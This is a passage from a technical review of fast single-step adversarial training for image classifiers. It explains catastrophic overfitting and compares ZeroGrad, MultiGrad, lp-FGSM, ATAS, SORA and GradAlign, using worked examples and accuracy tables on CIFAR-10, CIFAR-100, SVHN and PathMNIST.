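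Suppose the loss gradient for four pixel values is (0.60, −0.35, 0.04, −0.01), measured as the change in loss per 1/255, and the budget is 8/255. Ignoring the noise, FGSM changes the values by (8, −8, 8, −8) in units of 1/255. ZeroGrad, set to drop the smaller half of the gradient entries by magnitude, changes them by (8, −8, 0, 0). If the loss were linear, FGSM would raise it by 8.00 and ZeroGrad by 7.60, only 5% less.

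If the loss also has the same slight curvature in every pixel value, changing a pixel value with gradient g by δ changes the loss by gδ − 0.01δ².

| Gradient component | Straight-line change at the full step | Actual change at the full step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +4.80 | +4.16 |
| −0.35 | +2.80 | +2.16 |
| 0.04 | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.56 |
| All four (FGSM) | +8.00 | +5.44 |
| First two only (ZeroGrad) | +7.60 | +6.32 |

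Curvature reduces each component's contribution to the loss increase by 0.64. The strong components still raise the loss, but for the weak ones this reduction is larger than the gain from the slope, so moving them by the full step lowers the loss. Moving the weakest component beyond 1/255 is no longer harmful, but the sign step moves it by 8/255. ZeroGrad produces the stronger attack even though it changes only half as many values as the sign step.

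Teymourian and colleagues explain ZeroGrad in this way. Their derivation pairs each pixel's slope with its own curvature, which is exact only if the pixels don't interact, as in the example. Pixels do interact in a real network, so the argument is a guide to what can go wrong rather than a proof.

Golgooni and colleagues distrusted small gradient components for a different reason. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so if a component is close to zero, a tiny change in the network's weights can flip its sign and move that pixel's perturbation from one edge of the budget to the other. The ordinary weight gradient doesn't include this dependence of the perturbation on the weights. They argue that the omitted term can become enormous near a minimum of the training loss, and that the weight update then does too. Adversarially trained networks also tend to develop sparser input gradients,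 with more components near zero, which would explain why the collapse often comes late.

In their CIFAR-10 run, the network's weights changed abruptly in the same epoch as the collapse, and so did the perturbations of a fixed batch of images. Zeroing the weakest 35% of the components removed the jump in the perturbations. The timing doesn't show whether the large weight update causes the collapse or results from it. A small experiment with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, tests this more directly. They trained with RS-FGSM at a step of 2ε, which normally ends in collapse. A clipping value of 0.06 prevented collapse and gave 45.48% robust accuracy, but it also hampered ordinary learning, and clean accuracy was only 69.04%. A looser value of 0.10 raised clean accuracy to 78.23%, but some runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 31.11% with a standard deviation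 of 22 points.

Another of their measurements supports the idea that weak components are unreliable. One epoch before an FGSM-trained network collapsed, FGSM moved 17.58% of pixel values in the opposite direction to PGD-10. Removing the weakest 40% of components reduced this to 6.49% of all pixel values, which implies that about 28% of the removed components had the wrong sign, compared with about 11% of the rest. One epoch after the collapse, these rates were about 50% and 48%, so even the strong components pointed in almost random directions. Filtering can therefore keep a single step accurate before the collapse, but it can do little afterward.

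### Keeping only the consistent signs

Some small gradient components are reliable, and dropping them weakens the attack unnecessarily. MultiGrad, the second method in the same paper, computes the input gradient at several random starting points, usually three, and keeps only the components whose sign is the same at all of them, regardless of their size. It then applies a step of ε to the clean image. The average size of its perturbations implies that MultiGrad dropped about 11% of the pixel values in the second epoch of a CIFAR-10 run and about 23% in the 52nd, both below ZeroGrad's fixed 35%.

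Golgooni and colleagues tested both methods with PreActResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. They averaged the clean and PGD-50-10 accuracies over two runs. For SVHN, they used validation images to choose the best checkpoint.

| Data | Method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 84.32% | 45.10% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | ZeroGrad | 81.61% | 47.55% | 43.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | MultiGrad | 81.38% | 47.85% | 44.39% |
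| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 training | 81.88% | 50.04% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | RS-FGSM, step ε | 56.94% | 23.78% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ZeroGrad | 53.70% | 25.08% | 21.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | MultiGrad | 53.32% | 25.31% | 21.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 training | 51.29% | 26.79% | – |
| SVHN | RS-FGSM, step 0.875ε | 92.25% | 38.73% | – |
| SVHN | ZeroGrad | 88.36% | 39.42% | 30.07% |
| SVHN | MultiGrad | 90.25% | 43.66% | 38.20% |
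| SVHN | PGD-10 training | 91.92% | 52.08% | – |

On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad beats RS-FGSM by two and a half points under PGD but by almost nothing under AutoAttack. On SVHN, ZeroGrad's accuracy is more than nine points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with five and a half points lower for MultiGrad. Both methods prevented catastrophic overfitting, but neither came close to PGD-10 training on SVHN.

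ZeroGrad took 22.6 minutes to train, about as long as RS-FGSM at 22.5 minutes. MultiGrad took 43.9 minutes because it computes four gradients per update instead of two. Two-step PGD training took 33.8 minutes and reached 48.43% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than MultiGrad. MultiGrad's main advantage is that its three attack gradients don't depend on one another, so separate processors can compute them at the same time.

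Both methods move fewer pixels, so they may work partly by making the perturbation smaller, as RS-FGSM does. Filtering also produces a better attack for the same amount of change. On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad's average change per pixel value was about 6.5/255, compared with 6.8/255 for RS-FGSM at its recommended step. This reduction could explain why ZeroGrad is stable at a step of 2ε, but not why its accuracy under PGD is higher. Shortening the RS-FGSM step to ε reduced the average change to about 6.0/255, below either new method, but the resulting network reached only 45.44% accuracy.

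### How much to drop

ZeroGrad works best when it drops as few gradient components as it can while still preventing catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.00% when it dropped 30% of the components, 47.31% at 40% and 45.98% at 50%. The smallest safe share depends on the setting. Golgooni and colleagues used 45% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on SVHN. They suspect that large areas of background in SVHN images contribute many weak gradients. On CIFAR-10, a wider network also needed 45%, as did a longer run of 102 epochs on the smaller network.

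They suggest adjusting the share during training. Training starts with a low share, and if the network collapses, it resumes from a checkpoint just before the collapse with a higher one. They trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 this way, raising the share from 25% to 45%, but the best robust accuracy was only 42.27%. MultiGrad was easier to tune. Its robust accuracy was between 47.87% and 48.31% with two, four or five starting points, and with three it trained for 202 epochs without collapsing.

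At ε = 16/255, MultiGrad collapsed with its usual step. ZeroGrad avoided collapse by using a shorter step of 1.5ε and dropping 60% of the gradient entries, but its accuracy under PGD was only 19.29%, well below N-FGSM's 27.67%.

### lp-FGSM, a gradual filter

ZeroGrad's cutoff is abrupt. A component just above the threshold moves by the full amount, and one just below it gets no push at all. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, replaced the cutoff with a gradual reduction. If g is the input gradient, their attack, lp-FGSM, is

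δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The power applies to each component separately, and ‖g‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of the components' absolute values raised to the power q. The formula gives the best perturbation for a linear loss when the attacker must keep the p-norm of δ within ε. As p grows without limit, q approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0, and every nonzero component moves by ε, as in FGSM. At p = 2 each component moves in proportion to its gradient. For the four-component gradient used above and a budget of 8/255, the moves in units of 1/255 are:

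| p | g = 0.60 | g = −0.35 | g = 0.04 | g = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (FGSM) | 8.00 | −8.00 | 8.00 | −8.00 |
| 32 | 7.88 | −7.74 | 7.22 | −6.90 |
| 4 | 7.21 | −6.02 | 2.92 | −1.84 |
| 2 | 6.90 | −4.02 | 0.46 | −0.11 |

Lowering p also shrinks the whole perturbation, much more so in a real image because the p-norm adds up contributions from thousands of values. If all 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 gradient were equally strong, there would be no weak ones to filter out, but each input value would still move by only 6.2/255 at p = 32, 1.1/255 at p = 4 and 0.14/255 at p = 2.

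That is probably why no fixed value of p works well. Mehouachi and Jabari trained networks for 30 epochs at 8/255 with p between 2 and very large values. At p = 2 or 4, training was stable, but accuracy under PGD-50 was only 20% to 40%. At 32 and above, the networks were more robust at first and then collapsed. The highest usable p varied by dataset. It was roughly 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and higher on SVHN, while training on CIFAR-100 already failed at 16.

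The observation that motivated the method has the same difficulty. Training against perturbations with a 2-norm of at most 32/255 did not collapse, while ordinary FGSM training at 8/255 did. They attribute the difference to the norm. But a 2-norm of 32/255 spread over 3,072 values allows a typical change of 0.6/255 per value, so the two attacks also differ greatly in size.

### Choosing p from the gradient

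Mehouachi and Jabari adjust p separately for each training image, according to how concentrated its gradient is. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, adapted from physics, where it describes how many sites an electron effectively occupies:

PR = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. The ratio ranges from 1, if only one component is nonzero, to the number of components d, if all have the same magnitude. For the four-component example it is 1.00² / 0.4842 = 2.07, so about two of the four components matter.

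The participation ratio also gives the angle θ between the gradient and the FGSM step, since cos θ = √(PR/d). In the example the angle is 44°. Lowering p turns the step toward the gradient. The method has one setting, β, which specifies the fraction by which the angle should shrink, and a first-order approximation then gives

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1) / ΔH

The entropy gap ΔH describes how quickly the angle shrinks as q rises above 1. It equals the plain average of −log ρᵢ minus the average weighted by ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is each absolute gradient component divided by the sum of all of them. In the example, ΔH is 1.50. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 39.7° and p is about 22. With β = 0.01, p is about 200 and the step is almost the same as FGSM's.

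They hypothesize that collapse occurs when the full sign step is used with a concentrated gradient, so p should fall as the gradient becomes more concentrated. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because p also depends on the entropy gap. The gradient (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) has a participation ratio of 3.3, so it is less concentrated than the first example, but at β = 0.1 the formula gives it a lower p, about 14, because its entropy gap is only 0.23. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, the participation ratio and the entropy gap both dropped sharply at the collapse, and in that case the formula does lower p. These measurements don't show that the gradient became concentrated before the collapse.

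They also prove that adding independent random noise to a gradient usually raises its participation ratio, provided the noise overwhelms enough of the weak components. This might help explain why random starts work. But they caution that noise added to an image passes through the network and may not act like independent noise on the gradient.

### How well lp-FGSM works

With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adaptive lp-FGSM reached 51.31% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 49.51% for N-FGSM and 48.32% for ZeroGrad. Under AutoAttack, its lead over N-FGSM was less than one point (42.43% against 41.65%). At 16/255, lp-FGSM led N-FGSM by twelve points under PGD (37.16% against 25.11%), while ZeroGrad reached only 14.66%, with 75.43% clean accuracy. The lead over N-FGSM fell to about three points under AutoAttack (25.89% against 22.50%), so much of lp-FGSM's advantage at large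 budgets appears only under PGD, the weaker test.

A 2026 revision of the paper tests lp-FGSM under the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark, which uses ResNet-18, 100 epochs and averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, lp-FGSM alone reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.28% for FGSM training, and took 2% longer to train. The revision also combines lp-FGSM with two techniques from the benchmark's strongest single-step methods, starting the attack from a noisy image and adding a loss term that keeps the network's outputs on the noisy and attacked images similar. This version reached 49.62%, less than one point below the benchmark's best multi-step result, and took 1.42 times as long to train as FGSM.

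To see what the lp step contributed, Mehouachi and Jabari trained the same recipe with an ordinary FGSM step. Training collapsed on one of three random seeds, with validation accuracy under PGD-10 falling from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The best checkpoint from that run reached 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two runs averaged 49.34%, almost as much as the lp version, but their clean accuracy was about three points lower. Nearly all the gain in robust accuracy over plain lp-FGSM therefore comes from the noise and the extra loss term. The lp step seems to add stability and clean accuracy, though three runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the FGSM version would fail.

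β still needs to be chosen carefully. In the original experiments, it was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100, and training did not collapse on either dataset over 200 epochs. In the benchmark experiments, Mehouachi and Jabari chose 0.04 using CIFAR-10 validation images and kept it for CIFAR-100, where lp-FGSM alone collapsed late in training. Its reported accuracy of 24.27% under AutoAttack comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, and they recommend a larger β for CIFAR-100. The version with noise and the extra loss term was stable on CIFAR-100 and reached 26.40%.

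### Overfitting to one perturbation size

Changing the direction of the attack step doesn't address FGSM's other weakness, its fixed step size, which allows epsilon overfitting. Kim, Lee and Lee had already described this effect in 2020 as a distortion of the decision boundary.

Teymourian and colleagues also tested their collapsed network, which had failed at 2/255 but not at 6/255, with steps against the gradient's sign. In this direction, accuracy was instead high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. Accuracy changed smoothly for small steps, so the loss near the image was curved but not jagged, and a simple curve might predict where the loss peaks.

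Kim, Lee and Lee searched along the FGSM direction. Their method computes that direction once, then runs the network at equally spaced points along the full step. As Golgooni and colleagues describe it, training then uses the smallest step that makes the network misclassify the image. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, where the loss changes by δ − 0.15δ², the changes at one third, two thirds and all of a full step of 8 are +1.60, +1.07 and −1.60. The search would therefore test points in the harmful region that FGSM jumps over.

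The method prevents the collapse in some settings, but the networks it produces are not very robust. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) tested it with ResNet-18 at 8/255 in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was high at 88.83%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.06%, compared with 42.95% for RS-FGSM. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy was 1.09%, so checking points inside the budget had not prevented a collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, whose figures Mehouachi and Jabari reprint, the method reached 51.46% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 but 38.33% under AutoAttack. This large gap suggests gradient masking.

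A likely reason is that the search stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, so the network trains on images that are only just misclassified. This hurts clean accuracy less but leaves stronger perturbations out of training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) did find that the method can benefit from a larger training budget, which FGSM and RS-FGSM cannot because they collapse. The search is also slow for a single-step method, taking Huang and colleagues 0.61 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.22 for RS-FGSM.

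### Smaller steps for images with large gradients

Huang and colleagues suspected that some training images contribute more to catastrophic overfitting than others. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using RS-FGSM with a safe step of 10/255 and ranked the images by the average length of their input gradients across epochs. Then they trained a new network with a step of 14/255 to provoke catastrophic overfitting. The loss surface became distorted first around the tenth of the images with the largest gradients, where the loss peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget. It was less distorted around the tenth with the smallest gradients.

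They also trained separate networks on the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the largest or smallest gradients, keeping the number of weight updates the same. At a step of 10/255, none of these networks collapsed. As the step grew, those trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. Because this experiment changes the training images, it is better evidence of a cause than the loss surfaces alone.

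A shorter step for every image would prevent the collapse but weaken the attack on images that don't need it. Their method, ATAS, sets the step for each image i separately:

αᵢ = γ / (c + √vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is a running average of the squared length of the image's gradient, in which each new value counts for half. The default c for CIFAR-10 is 0.01, and γ/c is 16/255, so an image whose gradient is close to zero gets a step of almost 16/255. The step is 8/255 when √vᵢ is 0.01 and 4/255 when it is 0.03.

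With a random start, a short step leaves the perturbation mostly noise. ATAS therefore starts from the perturbation it computed for the same image in the previous epoch, so that short steps can add up across epochs. This idea comes from an earlier method, ATTA, which uses the same step length for every image. It requires extra memory to store a perturbation for every training image.

| AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 | RS-FGSM | ATTA | ATAS | PGD-10 training |
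|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.95% | 42.51% | 45.38% | 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 46.84% | 48.72% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.73% | 21.03% | 22.62% | 23.04% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 24.42% | 25.03% | 27.11% |

ATAS and ATTA differ only in step length, so comparing them isolates its effect. The adaptive step in ATAS adds between half a point and three points. On ResNet-18, ATAS comes within 0.6 points of PGD-10 training in about a quarter of the time. The adaptive step alone can't explain the stability on the wider network, since ATTA didn't collapse there either. But when Huang and colleagues added the adaptive step to RS-FGSM on that network, it prevented RS-FGSM's collapse. The average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 in the RS-FGSM run, so the benefit came from distributing the step lengths differently rather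 than shortening them overall.

ATAS was not very sensitive to its settings. As γ/c varied from 12/255 to 20/255, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 45.20% and 45.60%. The method has a convergence proof, but the proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the pixels, which is not true of deep networks in general.

The length of the gradient is also an imperfect guide to the best step size. The first section compared two loss curves, δ − 0.15δ² and 5δ − 0.65δ². The second is five times as steep at the clean image, so ATAS would give it a shorter step, but its peak is slightly further away, at 3.85 instead of 3.33. A large gradient makes overshooting more dangerous, but finding the peak also requires some information about curvature.

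### Computing the step from curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates the curvature from two gradients. Let g be the input gradient before the attack step and s its vector of signs. If the loss is quadratic, moving by α along s changes it to

L(α) = L(0) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² sᵀHs

The slope at the start is ‖g‖₁ because multiplying each gradient component by its own sign gives its absolute value. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and sᵀHs is the curvature along the step. If the curvature is negative, the loss peaks where its derivative is zero:

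α* = −‖g‖₁ / sᵀHs

Computing H directly would be far too expensive. But after a trial step of length α, the gradient at the new point, g′, has a slope of sᵀg′ = ‖g‖₁ + α sᵀHs along the same line. Solving this for the curvature and substituting it above gives

α* = α / (1 − r), where r = sᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

Here, r is the ratio of the slope after the trial step to the slope before it. If r is 0, the trial step landed on the peak. A negative r means the step overshot, and a value between 0 and 1 means the peak lies further on. If r is 1 or more, the loss does not level off along the line, and the longest step allowed is best.

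In the example where the loss changes by δ − 0.15δ², the slope is 1 at the clean image and 1 − 0.3 × 8 = −1.4 after a full step of 8. The formula gives a corrected step of 8 / (1 + 1.4) = 3.33, exactly where the loss peaks. For the steeper curve, the slopes are 5 and −5.4, so r is −5.4 / 5 = −1.08 and the corrected step is 8 / 2.08 = 3.85, which is also exactly at the peak.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation. Training already runs backpropagation on the attacked image to update the weights, and extending it by one layer gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. Teymourian and colleagues also use the agreement between the two gradients, which they call PertAlign, as a warning signal.

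However, SORA computes the second gradient only after it has attacked the image. Taking the corrected step would require another pass through the network, so SORA applies the correction to the next batch instead. This assumes that the curvature is similar across images and changes little from one weight update to the next. A running average of r, in which each new batch counts for 5%, smooths out the differences. Unlike in ATAS, all images in a batch share one value.

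The practical formula also replaces the trial step in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 5.1/255. It caps the result at 2ε:

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − r))

With a fixed numerator, the computed step is no longer exact even for a quadratic loss. In the example, a trial step of 8 would lead to a next step of 5.1 / 2.4 = 2.1 instead of 3.33. If SORA kept training on this same curve with no randomness, the running average would settle at a step of √(5.1 × 3.33) = 4.1. That step still achieves 94% of the maximum loss increase, so the approximation does little harm in this case.

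SORA draws a separate step between 0 and α* for each pixel value, so the average step is half of α* and at most ε. It starts from uniform noise within the budget and, like N-FGSM, doesn't clip the total perturbation back to the budget.

### When the adaptive step matters

At a budget of 8/255, the constant of 0.02 means that SORA shortens the step only when r falls below about 0.68, meaning the slope has lost about a third of its initial value. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest step in all but a few early batches, so it was effectively a noise method with random step lengths. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.64%, about the same as N-FGSM's 48.73%. A longer step is always better if the loss curves upward along the attack direction, so SORA's use of the longest step fits Mehouachi and Jabari's plots, which show the loss around CIFAR-10 training images curving upward after ten epochs of stable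 training.

On PathMNIST, the set of medical images on which N-FGSM failed, SORA instead adjusted its step throughout training. Teymourian and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, using PreActResNet-18.

| SORA variant on PathMNIST | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| No random sampling of the step | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
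| Step size clamped | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| No adaptive step | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

The adaptive step provides nearly all the benefit but lowers clean accuracy by about five points. When training fails without it, accuracy under FGSM also drops by half, whereas in a typical collapse it rises.

These results depend on careful tuning. SORA uses the same constant and averaging rate on every dataset, but Teymourian and colleagues chose them on PathMNIST because the settings made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. With the larger constant, SORA doesn't shorten the step until the slope has fallen about 80% from its initial value, which may be too late. Lowering the averaging rate from 5% to 2% reduced accuracy to 35.84%.

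## Adding a penalty that aligns input gradients

The methods in the previous section adapt the attack step to the curvature of the loss near an image. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced GradAlign, a penalty that changes the network instead. It keeps the direction of the input gradient nearly constant throughout the perturbation budget, so that a full FGSM step remains a good attack. They had concluded that random starts help by shrinking the perturbation, and they wanted a remedy that leaves it at full size.

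### Why aligned gradients help a single step

The penalty is based on gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at a clean image x and at x + η, where η is the uniform noise that RS-FGSM starts from. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

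If the gradient points in the same direction everywhere within the perturbation budget, even if its length varies, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. The loss then depends on the image only through one linear score, as in logistic regression.

When alignment is low, the signs that FGSM relies on are correct only near the clean image. If the matching components of two gradients behave like correlated normal variables, they have the same sign at about 90% of pixel values when the cosine is 0.95, but at only about 52%, close to chance, when it is 0.05. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a cosine of 0.95 before and 0.05 after the collapse of a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The drop took no more than an epoch, and at the same time the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in the same direction.

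The timing alone doesn't show that lost alignment causes the collapse. Adding a penalty is a better test, because it controls the alignment directly.

### One update with GradAlign

GradAlign adds one term to the usual training loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)))

The first term is the loss on the FGSM-attacked image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One update has five steps:

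1. Compute the input gradient at the clean image.
2. Take the full FGSM step with that gradient.
3. Draw the noise η and compute a second input gradient at x + η.
4. Compute the cosine of the two gradients, subtract it from 1 and multiply by λ.
5. Add the result to the loss on the attacked image, and update the weights to reduce the sum.

Suppose an image has two pixel values and the two gradients are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and each has length √1.04, so their cosine is 0.4 / 1.04 = 0.385. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × (1 − 0.385) = 0.123. It would be zero for gradients in the same direction and 0.4 for gradients in opposite directions.

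Doubling the length of either gradient leaves the penalty unchanged, so shrinking the gradients alone doesn't reduce it. However, the cosine is an imperfect measure of whether FGSM would take the same step from both points, because that depends only on the signs of the gradient components. In the example, all the components are positive, so the steps would be the same despite the low cosine. The gradients (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a much higher cosine, 0.923, but would produce different steps.

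The penalty alone doesn't make a network robust. A linear classifier has perfectly aligned gradients but is still easy to attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the penalty but removed the FGSM attack from training, robustness did not improve significantly.

### Differentiating through a gradient

To reduce the penalty, the optimizer uses its derivative with respect to each weight. The penalty depends on the weights through input gradients, which are themselves derivatives, so this calculation involves mixed second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to a pixel and once with respect to a weight. For a network with one weight w, one pixel x and the loss ½(wx)², the input gradient is w²x, and its derivative with respect to w is 2wx.

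GradAlign needs double backpropagation to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the network's weights. Ordinary FGSM training never computes this derivative, because it treats the finished perturbation as a constant. In double backpropagation, a first backward pass computes the input gradient while the software records every operation. A second backward pass then runs through the recorded operations and the original forward computation. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) traces the name to Drucker and LeCun, who penalized the size of the input gradient in 1991.

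In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) points out that a penalty on input gradients can jump as the weights of a ReLU network change. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so its slope jumps when its input crosses zero. Etmann argues that these jumps do little harm in practice because training averages over batches of images.

The extra pass makes training take about three times as long as it does with plain FGSM. Later penalties such as ELLE avoid this pass by using only loss values.

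### A collapse traced to one filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also looked for the source of the nonlinearity in a network small enough to inspect. It had one convolutional layer with four 3×3 filters, ReLU units, and one fully connected layer. They trained it with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6, as deep networks do. The loss under PGD grew tenfold while the loss under FGSM fell.

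One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. The filter kept its shape for the rest of training, but its weights and the weights leading out of it grew much larger, unlike those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

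A Laplace filter is very sensitive to noise. A common version multiplies the centre pixel by −4 and its four direct neighbours by 1, so its output is zero on a flat patch and often close to zero on a clean image. Uniform noise of up to 10/255 has a standard deviation of 5.8/255, which this filter increases to about 26/255. A filter that averages nine pixels would reduce it to about 2/255. A little noise can therefore push the Laplace filter's output across the threshold of the ReLU unit.

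For a network with one filter and non-overlapping patches, the effect on the cosine follows from a short formula:

cos = Σ uᵢ² aᵢ bᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ² aᵢ · Σ uᵢ² bᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the outgoing weight for patch i, aᵢ is 1 if the ReLU unit is active there on the clean image and 0 if not, and bᵢ is the same for the noisy image. Only the pattern of active patches matters. Suppose there are 100 patches with equal outgoing weights. If 2 are active on the clean image and 50 on the noisy one, with one patch in common, the cosine is 1 / √(2 × 50) = 0.1. Similarly, the trained filter was inactive on most of the clean image, and noise activated it on nearly half of the patches.

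A new network's input gradients start out fairly well aligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a randomly initialized one-layer network with many filters and patches has an alignment of at least 0.5, and close to 1 when the budget is small. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

The demonstration shows that a network can collapse without being deep or having a huge number of weights. It doesn't identify the cause in larger networks, where the researchers could not find individual filters responsible, so they chose a penalty on the whole network's gradients.

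### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The main experiments used PreActResNet-18, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 12/255 on SVHN. Training lasted 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, without early stopping. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10, measured on 1,000 test images and averaged over five random seeds.

| Data and budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | FGSM + GradAlign | PGD-2 training | PGD-10 training |
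|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02% | 45.10% | 47.58% | 48.43% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 28.88% | 9.92% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04% | 0.00% | 42.08% | 47.28% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 24.04% | 14.30% | 38.32% |

All the methods did about equally well up to perturbation budgets of 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Beyond that, GradAlign was the only single-step method in the table that never collapsed. It also did not collapse at 24/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10, or in training runs of up to 200 epochs, though longer training slightly lowered robust accuracy through ordinary robust overfitting. The 32/255 result shows only that training was stable and has no practical use, because the network classified just 23.07% of clean images correctly.

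Results with two-step PGD (PGD-2) training are further evidence that the penalty works by preventing collapse. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, only some PGD-2 runs collapsed, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points. Adding GradAlign raised average robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80% and cut the standard deviation to 0.42 points. At 8/255, where PGD-2 training was already stable, the penalty did not help.

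The direction of the gradients seems to matter more than their size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM with a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, much like Drucker and LeCun's. This combination prevented collapse at 8/255, but at 16/255 robust accuracy averaged 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

GradAlign remained less robust than PGD-10 training. The gap on CIFAR-10 was two and a half points at 8/255 and more than four at 16/255. On SVHN it was 10 points at 8/255 and 14 at 12/255, where GradAlign's 24.04% is not far above the 18.50% that a network would score by giving every image the most common label. Aligning input gradients evidently lets one-step training achieve much, but not all, of the robustness of ten-step training.

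Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 44.54% accuracy and RS-FGSM reached 42.80%. Both were two to three points below their accuracy under PGD, a gap typical of models without gradient masking. At 16/255, GradAlign reached 20.56%, eight points below its PGD accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues later obtained similar results of 44.36% and 19.00% with N-FGSM, which needs no penalty.

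The ImageNet experiments did not clearly test GradAlign. At 6/255, plain FGSM reached 20.6% robust accuracy and FGSM with GradAlign 20.3%, so there was no collapse for the penalty to prevent. RS-FGSM did collapse, to 0.1%. In De Jorge and colleagues' experiments at the same budget, plain FGSM collapsed and RS-FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with other random seeds because of the computation required, and chance or small differences in the training setup could explain the disagreement.

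### Random and adversarial directions

GradAlign compares the clean image with a random point, but an attacker doesn't choose points at random. Teymourian and colleagues object that the loss usually curves more in adversarial directions than in random ones, so the penalty may miss the curvature that matters. They show that, for a small perturbation δ,

1 − cos ≈ ½ ‖(Hδ)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where g is the input gradient, H is again the matrix of second derivatives, and (Hδ)⊥ is the part of Hδ perpendicular to g. The cosine therefore depends on the curvature that δ happens to meet.

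If the loss curved only along the FGSM direction, the formula would give a CIFAR-10 image a penalty about 9,000 times smaller at a random point than at the FGSM point. The image has 3,072 pixel values, so the FGSM step has a squared component of 3,072ε² along that direction, while random noise has an average of ε²/3.

In real collapses, however, alignment with random points falls almost to zero, which means that the loss has become strongly curved in most directions. Teymourian and colleagues themselves found that their measure, which uses the attacked image, was usually lower than GradAlign's during stable training, but that the gap disappeared during the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got similar results when they replaced the random point with the FGSM point. The objection is therefore weak for CIFAR-10, although curvature might be concentrated in fewer directions on other data.

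### Does the penalty constrain the network too much?

Teymourian and colleagues also write that GradAlign "overconstrains the model and reduces clean accuracy". In the original CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, clean accuracy was lower with GradAlign (81.00%) than with RS-FGSM (84.32%). But most of this difference could come from the stronger attack used with GradAlign, which trained on full-size FGSM perturbations while RS-FGSM trained on smaller ones. PGD-10 training had a clean accuracy of 81.88%, close to GradAlign's.

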